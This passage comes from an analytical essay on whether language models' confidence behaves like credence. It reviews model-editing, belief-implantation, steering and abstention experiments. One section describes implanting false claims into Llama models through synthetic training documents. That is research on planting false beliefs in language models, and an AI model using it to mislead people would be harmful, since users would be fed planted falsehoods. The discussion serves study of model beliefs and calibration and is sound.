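The most direct way to look for such effects is to change one thing a model treats as true and see what else changes. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, using a partly invented world so that they could calculate the right consequences exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences using names and facts from the database Wikidata, and built in dependencies, such as one between where people studied and what they do for a living. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They then used brief extra training to change one fact at a time in the language model, and compared its probabilities with the Bayesian model's.

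One of the 5,000 test cases changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new university a high probability but didn't update her occupation correctly. The edit didn't even carry over to the same sentence with "is true" added at the end. Across all the edits that should have changed the answer to a second question, the model got the edited fact right every time and the second answer right 1% of the time. The average error in its probabilities for the second answer rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

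The edit may explain this result, which otherwise looks like an extreme case of Stich's isolation. Hase and colleagues doubt that a few training steps on one sentence would trigger whatever process a model has for revising its beliefs. If a surgeon could make a man answer "Madrid" whenever someone asked where he had studied, we would learn little about his beliefs from his failure to conclude that he speaks Spanish. The model was also small and seems not to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean.

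Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got much better results with a larger model and a slower method. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that took it for granted, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried editing the weights directly and stating the claim in the prompt.

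They then gave the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. A separate model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Models trained on the documents usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, unless the claim was absurd. Even an absurd claim could affect answers on other topics. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law sometimes changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

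Direct editing mostly failed on these tests, although the researchers used the same Llama model and broke the same story into single-sentence edits. So the way the researchers changed the fact in the 2024 experiment probably explains much of its isolation. A large model can use a new claim widely if it learns it in something like the way it learned everything else.

But some of this spread may not be inference. The documents described a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications, so a model could have learned those implications separately. Stich's example of the linguist suggests a cleaner test, with an answer that no training document would contain. A researcher could tell the model that if bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, there is a prize in the red box, and then ask where the prize is.

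Neither experiment tests whether a model's degree of confidence in a premise affects its confidence in the conclusion. Slocum and colleagues recorded only which version of the facts each answer fitted. Hase and colleagues compared probabilities, but their edits aimed to make the new fact nearly certain. A further experiment could raise a model's confidence in a premise from 0.4 to 0.8 and measure how its confidence in the conclusion changes.

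Asserting the claim in the prompt also affected the answers to related questions. However, these models often abandoned the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns, whereas models trained on documents kept most of the claims they had learned. A reader can work out who must have had the key in a detective story without believing the story, and the prompted models may have been doing something similar. A model that draws conclusions from a claim therefore doesn't necessarily believe it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make prompted claims hold up as well as trained ones by training a model on documents that match whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned claims under challenge more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

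A model that learns a claim from documents may not fully integrate it either. The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

An earlier experiment suggests that a model can spread a change further by working out the consequences itself and learning from them. In 2023, Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small T5 models on an artificial language that could only express the order of 200 items. If *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. Although the models were first trained only on consistent texts, their degrees of belief were inconsistent. The models became steadily more coherent when they wrote texts expressing their own provisional beliefs and then trained on those texts.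 This self-training also helped new evidence spread to related beliefs, and the models were less coherent when the researchers turned it off. A change that doesn't spread immediately may therefore still spread later, just as people need time to work out what follows from surprising news.

### Agreement among related answers

Other researchers check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, without changing the model. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples, so by that measure it was completely confident. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

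To find out which answers would hold up, they collected 2,000 facts and an average of about eight related questions for each. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question, $\hat p_0$, by the geometric mean of the shares for its *m* neighbours:

$$S = \hat p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

A model that always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 80% and 50% of the time scores about 0.80. Xu and colleagues compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 35% of the questions that a model had answered perfectly. When other speakers misled the Qwen3 model, its accuracy fell by 17.6% on the high-scoring questions and by 28.8% on the low-scoring ones. The other three models they tested also showed gaps of roughly 10 points.

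A model that knows the surrounding facts is thus more likely to keep its answer. Inference could explain this, because a model that knows a mathematician's career has reasons to reject a claim that someone else held his post. But the model may instead have seen more text about some people than others, which would strengthen each fact separately. Xu and colleagues also produced stability more directly, by training a Qwen2.5 model on 100 facts it hadn't known and teaching it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. It then got 60.6% right under interference, compared with 33.4% for the best of the other training methods. This training rewarded the model for keeping its answer rather than for drawing inferences.

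Even irrelevant context can reveal some fragile answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same general topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they stated that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the answers shifted. Across 16 models, correct answers tended to shift less. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a correct answer had a higher consistency score than a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 79% when the researchers only repeated the question. The improvement was larger on arithmetic problems (92% against 86%) and smaller on high-school statistics (60% against 58%).

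Wu and colleagues introduce their measure as a way to estimate whether a model's knowledge entails its answer. They cite failures such as the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". But adding an irrelevant sentence tests a different requirement of inference, that confidence shouldn't change when new information has no bearing on the question. It can't test whether a model infers "B is A" from "A is B".

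These stability tests share a limitation. A state completely cut off from inference would pass them, because no information could change it. Your confidence that the flat is empty should stay the same when someone mentions the price of flats, but it should fall when you hear that the holiday was cancelled. To detect a subdoxastic state, a researcher needs to test whether relevant information changes the answer, as well as whether irrelevant information doesn't.

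*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers trained probes on the internal activity of 12 models to estimate how far each model treats a statement as true, false or neither. A separate probe did the same for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". To measure the stability of a belief *P*, they took the other statements *x* that the model doesn't reject and calculated the share for which the probability of *P* given *x* stays above a threshold. For example, "Oslo is in Norway" loses stability if the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, even if it gives the first statement a high probability on its own.

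Average stability was typically about 0.88 for statements about the locations of cities, and 0.71 for statements about which drugs treat which diseases. A belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. When Dies and colleagues compared beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones changed more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. They also checked whether the probabilities for *P*, *x* and "Given *x*, *P*" were jointly coherent. Usually they were not exactly coherent, but making them so required only small adjustments, with a median between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

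This is encouraging, since the numbers came from the models' internal activity and not from answers, which a model could copy from one another. But some of the coherence may come from the probes, because the researchers trained them with labels based on a logic of conditionals. The experiment also measured how confident the models were in *P* on the supposition that *x* is true, which doesn't show that becoming less confident of *x* would change a model's confidence in *P*.

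### Inference with and without written steps

A language model can reach a conclusion within a single forward pass (one run of the text through its layers) or by writing out its reasoning. In a single pass, all the steps from the premises to a probability for the next token must fit into a fixed number of layers. If the model writes out its reasoning, each sentence becomes part of the input for later forward passes, so an intermediate conclusion can serve as a premise for anything that follows.

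Hase and colleagues measured probabilities from forward passes without written reasoning, so their small model couldn't work out a woman's occupation step by step. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models update more accurately when they reason in writing. But written reasoning doesn't always make conclusions more reliable. When other speakers misled it, the Qwen2.5 model that Xu and colleagues tested lost 25.7% of its accuracy on the low-scoring questions if it answered directly, and 31.6% if it reasoned first. It did slightly better than in both cases when asked to reconsider an answer it had already given.

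Writing the steps down also creates a new way to lose uncertainty. Suppose a model is 80% confident that your neighbour is on holiday, and would give her flat a 0.9 chance of being empty if she is away and 0.2 if she isn't. It writes, "She is on holiday, so the flat is probably empty." The text now contains the premise without the 80%. If the model then treats the premise as certain, it will give the flat a 0.9 chance of being empty, when the right figure is 0.76. The error grows with the number of premises. Five independent premises that each have a probability of 0.9 are all true only 59% of the time, but a model that states them without qualification and reasons from them as written treats all five as certain.

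*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about images, written reasoning raised the probability of the final answer's tokens even when the model was no more likely to be right. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length wasn't the cause. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning gradually settles on a conclusion, which makes the answer easy to predict from the preceding text. If so, the high probability reflects the model's commitment to what it has written. Slocum and colleagues found a similar commitment in Qwen3 32B after training it on false claims. Up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning barely changed how often it endorsed them, and a model that adopted a view early in its reasoning rarely reversed it.

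The lost uncertainty may still show up across repeated attempts. If the model writes "She is on holiday" in 80% of its attempts and the opposite in the rest, its average confidence that the flat is empty is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76, which is correct. But training that rewards correct answers pushes the model to write the likelier premise every time, which raises the average towards 0.9.

Researchers can also use a method outside the model to account for uncertainty in the premises. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a method that considers every combination of kept and dropped premises, estimates how well each one supports the conclusion, and averages the estimates, weighted by the probability of each combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added premise, so ten premises give 1,024. The resulting confidence in the conclusion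 depends on how probable the premises are, but the method does the weighing, so a good result wouldn't show that the model does it by itself.

A model could instead keep the uncertainty in its text by writing "She is probably on holiday." It then has to reason correctly with "probably". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests this with 14,320 questions. In one type, the premises are that Ashwin will go to a party if Savir does, and that Savir is probably going. The model should answer that Ashwin is probably going too. In another type, two things are each probable, and the model has to decide whether it follows that both will probably happen. It doesn't follow, because if each has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the probability of both is 0.49.

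Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy when the right answer was "Yes" or its accuracy when the right answer was "No", whichever was lower. This stops a model that always answers "Yes" from getting credit for half the questions. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance. Most models favoured one answer whatever the premises were, and writing the same negation differently changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

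This result counts against the view that models draw reliable conclusions from uncertain premises, but it doesn't show that the premises had no effect. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 when the inference is valid and 0.7 when it isn't would usually answer "Yes" in both cases, even though the premises affect its probabilities. Hasan and colleagues note that researchers can often remove a bias towards "Yes" by calibration. They also mention a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, who asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities and found its judgements internally coherent. That study used one fixed form of question and a stronger model than most of those in the benchmark, so both results may be right.

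Stich's distinction applies differently to a model's text than to its internal activity. Once a model has written "There is an 80% chance that she is on holiday", it can combine that sentence with anything else in the conversation, including a rule about prizes in red boxes that it has never seen before. The internal state that led it to write 80% may have far fewer connections to other information. The written 80% can be the model's credence only if its later reasoning uses that number, rather than treating the holiday as certain.

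## Whether confidence decides when the model answers or abstains

A credence should also guide choices. If a language model's confidence is a credence, the model should answer a question when it is confident enough and abstain when it isn't. This is hard to test because answers and abstentions are both made of tokens, so a measure of confidence based on token probabilities may simply measure the model's choice to answer or abstain.

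Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, avoided this by measuring models' confidence before giving them the option to abstain. They adapted the design from studies of animals that can decline a test when they are unsure. They mainly tested GPT-4o, but also Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

### Confidence before the choice

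The experiment used a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA with one right answer and three wrong ones per question. One question is about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options for each of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, but its token probabilities were much too high, so the researchers divided its logits by 4.1, the number that best matched confidence to accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The model's calibrated confidence is the rescaled probability of the option it chose. To get its verbal confidence, the researchers showed the model its own answer in a separate prompt and had it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

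Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt told the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a formula for the probability of abstaining:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

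Here *C* is the calibrated confidence from Phase 1 and *D* is how easy the question is, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options shuffled. Raising confidence by 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. They also tried to predict abstention from the question's wording and topic, and from how much relevant text a Wikipedia search found. When they put all the predictors on a common scale, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any other predictor.

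Confidence predicts abstention ten times better than weak predictors do, but it still leaves a lot unexplained. On a scale from 0 (no better than knowing the overall abstention rate) to 1 (perfect prediction), confidence alone scored 0.106. The 77% threshold is also uncertain, since the published coefficients for the version with confidence as the only predictor put it at about 56%.

The warning in the prompt could also make a model abstain without making it less confident about which option is best. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option 2, assuming that one of the four options is right. If the warning leads it to assign a 25% probability to none of them being right, its confidence in option 2 should fall to 60%, which may be low enough for it to abstain.

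### Steering the model towards or away from answering

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. For example, an unfamiliar name in a question might spread the model's probability more evenly across possible answers and, independently, make the model more likely to abstain.

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's confidence directly, by activation steering. Steering means adding a list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal activity. One way to find a direction for a property is to average the activity over cases that have the property and subtract the average over cases that lack it.

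The researchers needed access to the model's activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They took questions that it had answered correctly when it could have abstained, and calculated the margin between its confidence in the best of the four options and its confidence in the fifth, abstaining:

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5$$

They subtracted the average activity for 25 low-margin questions from the average for 25 high-margin questions. They then added the resulting direction, or its reverse, to the model's activity at the end of the prompt for 500 other questions. The additions were between 1.5% and 6% of the size of the normal activity.

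Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Steering had the most effect around the middle of the network. Gemma answered almost three times as many questions at the high-confidence extreme as at the low-confidence one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was only slightly lower, at 53.7% compared with 59.2%. About half of the extra answers were correct, so when steered towards low confidence, Gemma had abstained on many questions it could answer.

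### How much of the causal claim survives

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering changed Gemma's confidence, which in turn changed its choices. They base this on a mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. A medical researcher might use one to estimate how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. Here the intermediate step was the change in the margin:

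$$M = \Delta \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - \Delta C_5$$

They attribute 67.1% of the effect to this change and 26.2% to a change in the rule that relates confidence to abstention.

A strong statistical link between *M* and abstention is built into the design, so it doesn't show that confidence was the cause. *C*<sub>5</sub> is the rescaled probability of the token for abstaining, and Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained exactly when *C*<sub>5</sub> was higher than the other four. Suppose that before steering, its best option has a confidence of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, which were the averages. If steering changes these to 0.29 and 0.34, *M* is −0.17 and the model abstains. But anything that made it abstain would have to reverse the margin in this way, even something that only made the model prefer the digit 5.

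The analysis also found a direct effect of steering, worth about 39% of the total, so the three parts add up to over 130%. The 67.1% therefore isn't a share of a fixed total either. The researchers acknowledge that the parts needn't sum to 100% in this kind of model.

The direction itself may also be a mixture. On the low-margin questions, the model had lower confidence in the best option (0.29 on average, against 0.64) but higher confidence in abstaining (0.27 against 0.12). The direction may therefore represent a leaning towards abstaining, or the thought, suggested by the prompt, that none of the options is right. Models do seem to have something like the latter. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), researchers looked for the direction that did most to make models call a question unanswerable from a given passage. *U-Space* (2026) describes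 separate directions for different kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence, and reports that steering along them can make a model uncertain.

Another possibility is that steering affected only how the reply began. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards refusal made it start with refusal wording almost every time on questions it had got wrong. But only about a third of the complete replies were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Phase 3 couldn't have detected this because Gemma's replies were single digits.

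Finally, any disturbance of a network may change its behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a standard check for this: repeating the steering with random directions of the same length. Kumaran and colleagues report no such check. Random steering of this size seems unlikely to change abstention by 60 percentage points, but without the comparison we can't tell how much of the change was specific to their direction.

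The results still show that a small change in the middle of the network, before the model produces any output, can largely determine whether it answers. The effect also grew steadily with the size of the change, on questions the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. The evidence that this is a change in confidence comes mainly from Phase 2, where the researchers measured confidence before abstaining was possible.

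A later experiment avoids the overlap with the abstention option. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) recorded Gemma 4 31B's activity just after it answered a question and before any mention of abstaining. Kumaran found one direction by subtracting the average activity for 100 answers with low verbal confidence from the average for 100 with high verbal confidence, and found a second in the same way using calibrated confidence. Kumaran then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other.

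Steering Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence made it abstain more often when it later had to choose between giving its answer to a user and abstaining. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. Steering along the calibrated direction also changed how often it abstained. These results are better evidence that confidence has a causal role, because neither direction was derived from the option of abstaining. But the steering was 12% as large as normal activity, at least twice as large as in the first experiment, and Kumaran compared it only with no steering. Random directions would have been a more useful comparison.

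### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than *T*% confident, and varied *T* from 0 to 100. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would be indifferent between answering and abstaining when *T* equalled its confidence. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o's point of indifference was

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

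where *C* is its calibrated confidence as a percentage. At 80% confidence, this gives 144 − 97.6, or about 46. GPT-4o therefore abstained about half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80% and its instructions were to answer if it was more than 46% confident. The other models had different formulas:

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold in Phase 2 | Weight on confidence in Phase 4 | Indifferent at this *T* when 80% confident |
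|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | 67% |

The researchers interpret GPT-4o's low figure as caution, as if the model treated a wrong answer as worse than an unnecessary abstention. But the instruction refers to the model's own confidence, while the researchers calibrated *C* from outside the model. If GPT-4o's own confidence is 46% when *C* is 80%, it is following the instruction correctly.

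But this can't be the whole explanation. When *C* is below about 54%, the formula gives a negative threshold, so GPT-4o would usually abstain even if told to answer at any confidence above zero. Its abstention rate also rose gradually with the stated threshold. With *C* at 80%, the formula implies that it would abstain about 18% of the time at a threshold of 0 and 75% at a threshold of 80. So caution, or a general leaning towards abstaining, probably plays some part.

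Phase 4 also shows why the timing of the confidence measurement matters. With the Phase 1 measure, abstention depended about equally on confidence and on the threshold. With the Phase 4 probabilities, abstention seemed to depend almost completely on confidence (a correlation of −0.91) and very little on the threshold. But those probabilities already reflected the instruction, so they were closer to a record of the decision than to a cause of it.

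How often Gemma 3 abstained depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time at every threshold below 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100. With that prompt, Gemma's confidence helped predict its choices. But a person who understood both prompts would presumably act on her confidence the same way with each.

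A model that is told what confidence threshold to use also doesn't have to work one out from the penalty for a wrong answer. That task is harder, and frontier models largely failed at it when Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*

### Calibrated and verbal confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also compared how well different measures of confidence from Phase 1 predicted abstention in Phase 2. The scores below use the same scale from 0 to 1 as before, and every column includes the rival predictors:

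| Model | Rivals only | With raw probability | With calibrated confidence | With verbal confidence | With calibrated and verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Calibrated confidence did much better than the raw probabilities. The researchers suggest that calibration brings them closer to the model's internal confidence. This would fit the idea that post-training exaggerates a model's probabilities without destroying the information in them.

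But a simpler explanation may be that rescaling predicts abstention better just because it spreads out raw probabilities that bunch up near 1. If a model favours one of two options by 100 to 1 on one question and by 10,000 to 1 on another, the raw probabilities are almost the same, at 0.990 and 0.9999. Dividing GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 changes them to about 0.75 and 0.90. Kumaran and colleagues checked that the advantage remained after they standardised both measures, but standardising only shifts and stretches a scale, so it can't undo the bunching.

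Verbal and calibrated confidence each added information that the other lacked, and the correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Verbal confidence was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Calibrated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 53% to 60% for verbal confidence and 50% for chance.

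Two measures can each improve a prediction even if they measure the same thing. For instance, two faulty thermometers in one room will usually predict whether someone turns on the heating better together than either does alone. So these results don't show that a model has two kinds of confidence, but they count against treating either measure as the model's exact credence.

Both measures may also miss something important. The researchers found that Gemma 3's activity just before it answered in Phase 1 predicted whether it would abstain in Phase 2, even after they accounted for both measures and the rival predictors. They don't know what this extra information is. It could be part of the model's confidence that neither measure captures, or a tendency to abstain that has little to do with confidence.

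### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran's later study examines why verbal confidence predicts abstention so much better than it predicts correctness. The models answered a question and rated their confidence before any prompt mentioned the option to abstain. They were then shown their answer again and either committed to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or said "I don't know".

For each measure, Kumaran calculated how often it was higher for an answer the model committed to than for one it withheld, and how often it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. The decision–truth gap is the first rate minus the second. For example, if a measure is higher for the committed answer 75% of the time but higher for the right answer only 60% of the time, the gap is 0.15. The gap averaged 0.16 across all the tests of verbal confidence and was close to zero for calibrated confidence.

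We should expect this kind of gap from a credence. Suppose a model has perfectly calibrated credences and abstains whenever they are below 0.5. Its credences then perfectly predict whether it abstains, but only imperfectly predict which answers are right, since one in five answers with a credence of 0.8 will be wrong.

To rule this out as the whole explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence could predict. In models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention, typically putting 64% of pairs in the right order, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. When Kumaran instead removed the part of calibrated confidence that verbal confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both abstention and correctness. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer, which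 doesn't depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

Verbal confidence could still be a credence despite this. Suppose a driver overrates his sense of direction, so he is more confident of his route than his evidence justifies and doesn't stop to ask the way. The unjustified part of his confidence would help predict whether he asks for directions, but not whether he is on the right road. It is still part of his credence, because it affects his actions in the same way as the rest. Kumaran also accepts that an estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence.

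But readiness to commit can vary when credence doesn't. A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis might mention it to a colleague but not tell the patient until the test results arrive. If a model's verbal confidence measures its readiness to commit, it should change with the audience or the consequences of a mistake. If it is a credence, these should affect only what the model does with it. When Kumaran removed the advice to be careful from the instructions, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. But the models had reported their confidence before this change, so the result can't show whether that confidence measures readiness to commit or credence.

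The strongest evidence for commitment comes from Gemma 4's internal activity. A probe of that activity just after the model answered predicted whether it would later abstain, even though the prompt hadn't yet mentioned abstaining. Given one answer that the model later withheld and one that it kept, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time. A probe for correctness ranked only 66% of pairs correctly, but that difference is weak evidence, because a model that could tell which of its answers were wrong would probably have given different ones. It is more telling that the activity fell into two distinct clusters, and that the smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, almost exactly the share that the model later withheld (15.3%).

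A credence should come in degrees, so a state with only two settings looks more like a decision already made, or like all-or-nothing belief. But Kumaran found the clusters by looking along the direction that best separated the two kinds of answer, a method that tends to make any division look sharper than it is.

Training a model to report its accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that always makes the same mistake would therefore report high confidence in it. That confidence would be reasonable as a prediction of which answer the model will give,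 but not as a judgment of whether the answer is true.

### Newer models and other choices

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemma 3 from 2025, so the four-phase study provides little evidence by itself about the best current models. Kumaran's later study tested some newer models, including Gemma 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on questions ranging from simple facts to the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Verbal confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests of models that reasoned before answering. This supports the link between confidence and choice in newer models, but the steering experiments in both studies used only Gemma models.

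Commitment is also harder to separate from correctness in reasoning models. By the time they finish reasoning, the probability of their answer is usually close to 1, so it is a poor measure of the evidence. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than this probability did in four of the seven tests where Kumaran could compare the two.

Abstaining is only one of the choices that a credence should affect. Ramsey's traveller uses her confidence to decide whether it is worth crossing the fields to ask for directions. A language model makes a similar choice when it decides how long to think about a problem. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that models' reported confidence is related to whether they are right, but that they don't consistently reason for longer when they are less confident. The researchers then built a separate program that used the reported confidence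 to decide when a model should try again and when it should stop. This improved the results without changing the models, which suggests that the reported confidence contained useful information that the models weren't using.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes a similar gap within a single piece of reasoning. The researchers had four models rate their confidence in each step as they solved problems. They then cut off faulty solutions partway, replaced the last rating with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the models continue. The models responded to the inserted ratings, but when they wrote their own, they rarely gave a low one to the step where they had gone wrong.

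## Whether confidence is weighed against what is at stake

A model that declines questions when it is unsure might just have a fixed cutoff, such as answering whenever it is more than 60% confident. If its confidence is a credence, the model should weigh it against how good or bad each outcome would be, so the cutoff should be higher when a mistake would be worse.

### The answer-or-abstain rule

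Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p)\,c$$

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 when the penalty for a mistake, *c*, is 1 point, 0.9 when it is 9 and 0.99 when it is 99. At a confidence of 0.7, the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points if a mistake loses 1 point, so the model should answer. If a mistake loses 9 points, the expected score is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points, so it should abstain. Raising the penalty should therefore make a model abstain more often without lowering its confidence.

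### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues told ten models this scoring rule and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam. The models could answer or abstain, and they stated their confidence as a number.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is how a credence should behave. But the models hardly abstained any more often either. To measure what this cost them, the researchers calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. They divided all scores by 1 + *c* so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate the averages. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more:

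| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fitted the rule | Score from its own choices | Score from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Across the ten models, the rule improved scores by 0.31 to 0.69. At a penalty of 99, an improvement of 0.5 equals 50 points per question.

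These gains don't show that the stated confidence was informative. The questions were so hard that always abstaining would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models scored even with the rule. The measure in the third column is also strict for models that state high confidence. A model that states 95% confidence and answers at a penalty of 99 breaks the rule, but misses the threshold by only four percentage points. GPT-5 nano failed more clearly. It stated about 51% on average and still answered most questions when the threshold was at least 91%. On GPQA Diamond, where most models scored higher than they would have by always abstaining, the rule again improved every model's score, but only by 0.02 to 0.16 across all penalties.

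The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, because it included the instruction to "provide your best answer". However, a second version with added instructions to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, made almost no difference.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same rule to measure how useful a model's stated confidence is. Their Behavioral Alignment Score averages over all thresholds *t* from 0 to 1, where a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). Someone who relies on a stated confidence of *s* will accept the answer at every threshold up to *s*. If the answer is right, the score is *s*. If it is wrong, the score is

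$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1 - s)$$

A wrong answer scores −1.40 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score at a stated confidence of *s* is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so a model does best by stating the true probability.

The score detects differences that calibration error misses. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%), but their scores were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave near-total confidence to more of its wrong answers. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies the score to AI agents and warns that a single mistake made with near-total confidence can dominate the score.

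The Behavioral Alignment Score measures how well someone else would do by acting on a model's stated confidence. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the model's own behaviour, so a model could get an excellent score even if its confidence had no effect on its own choices.

### Gambles and supplied probabilities

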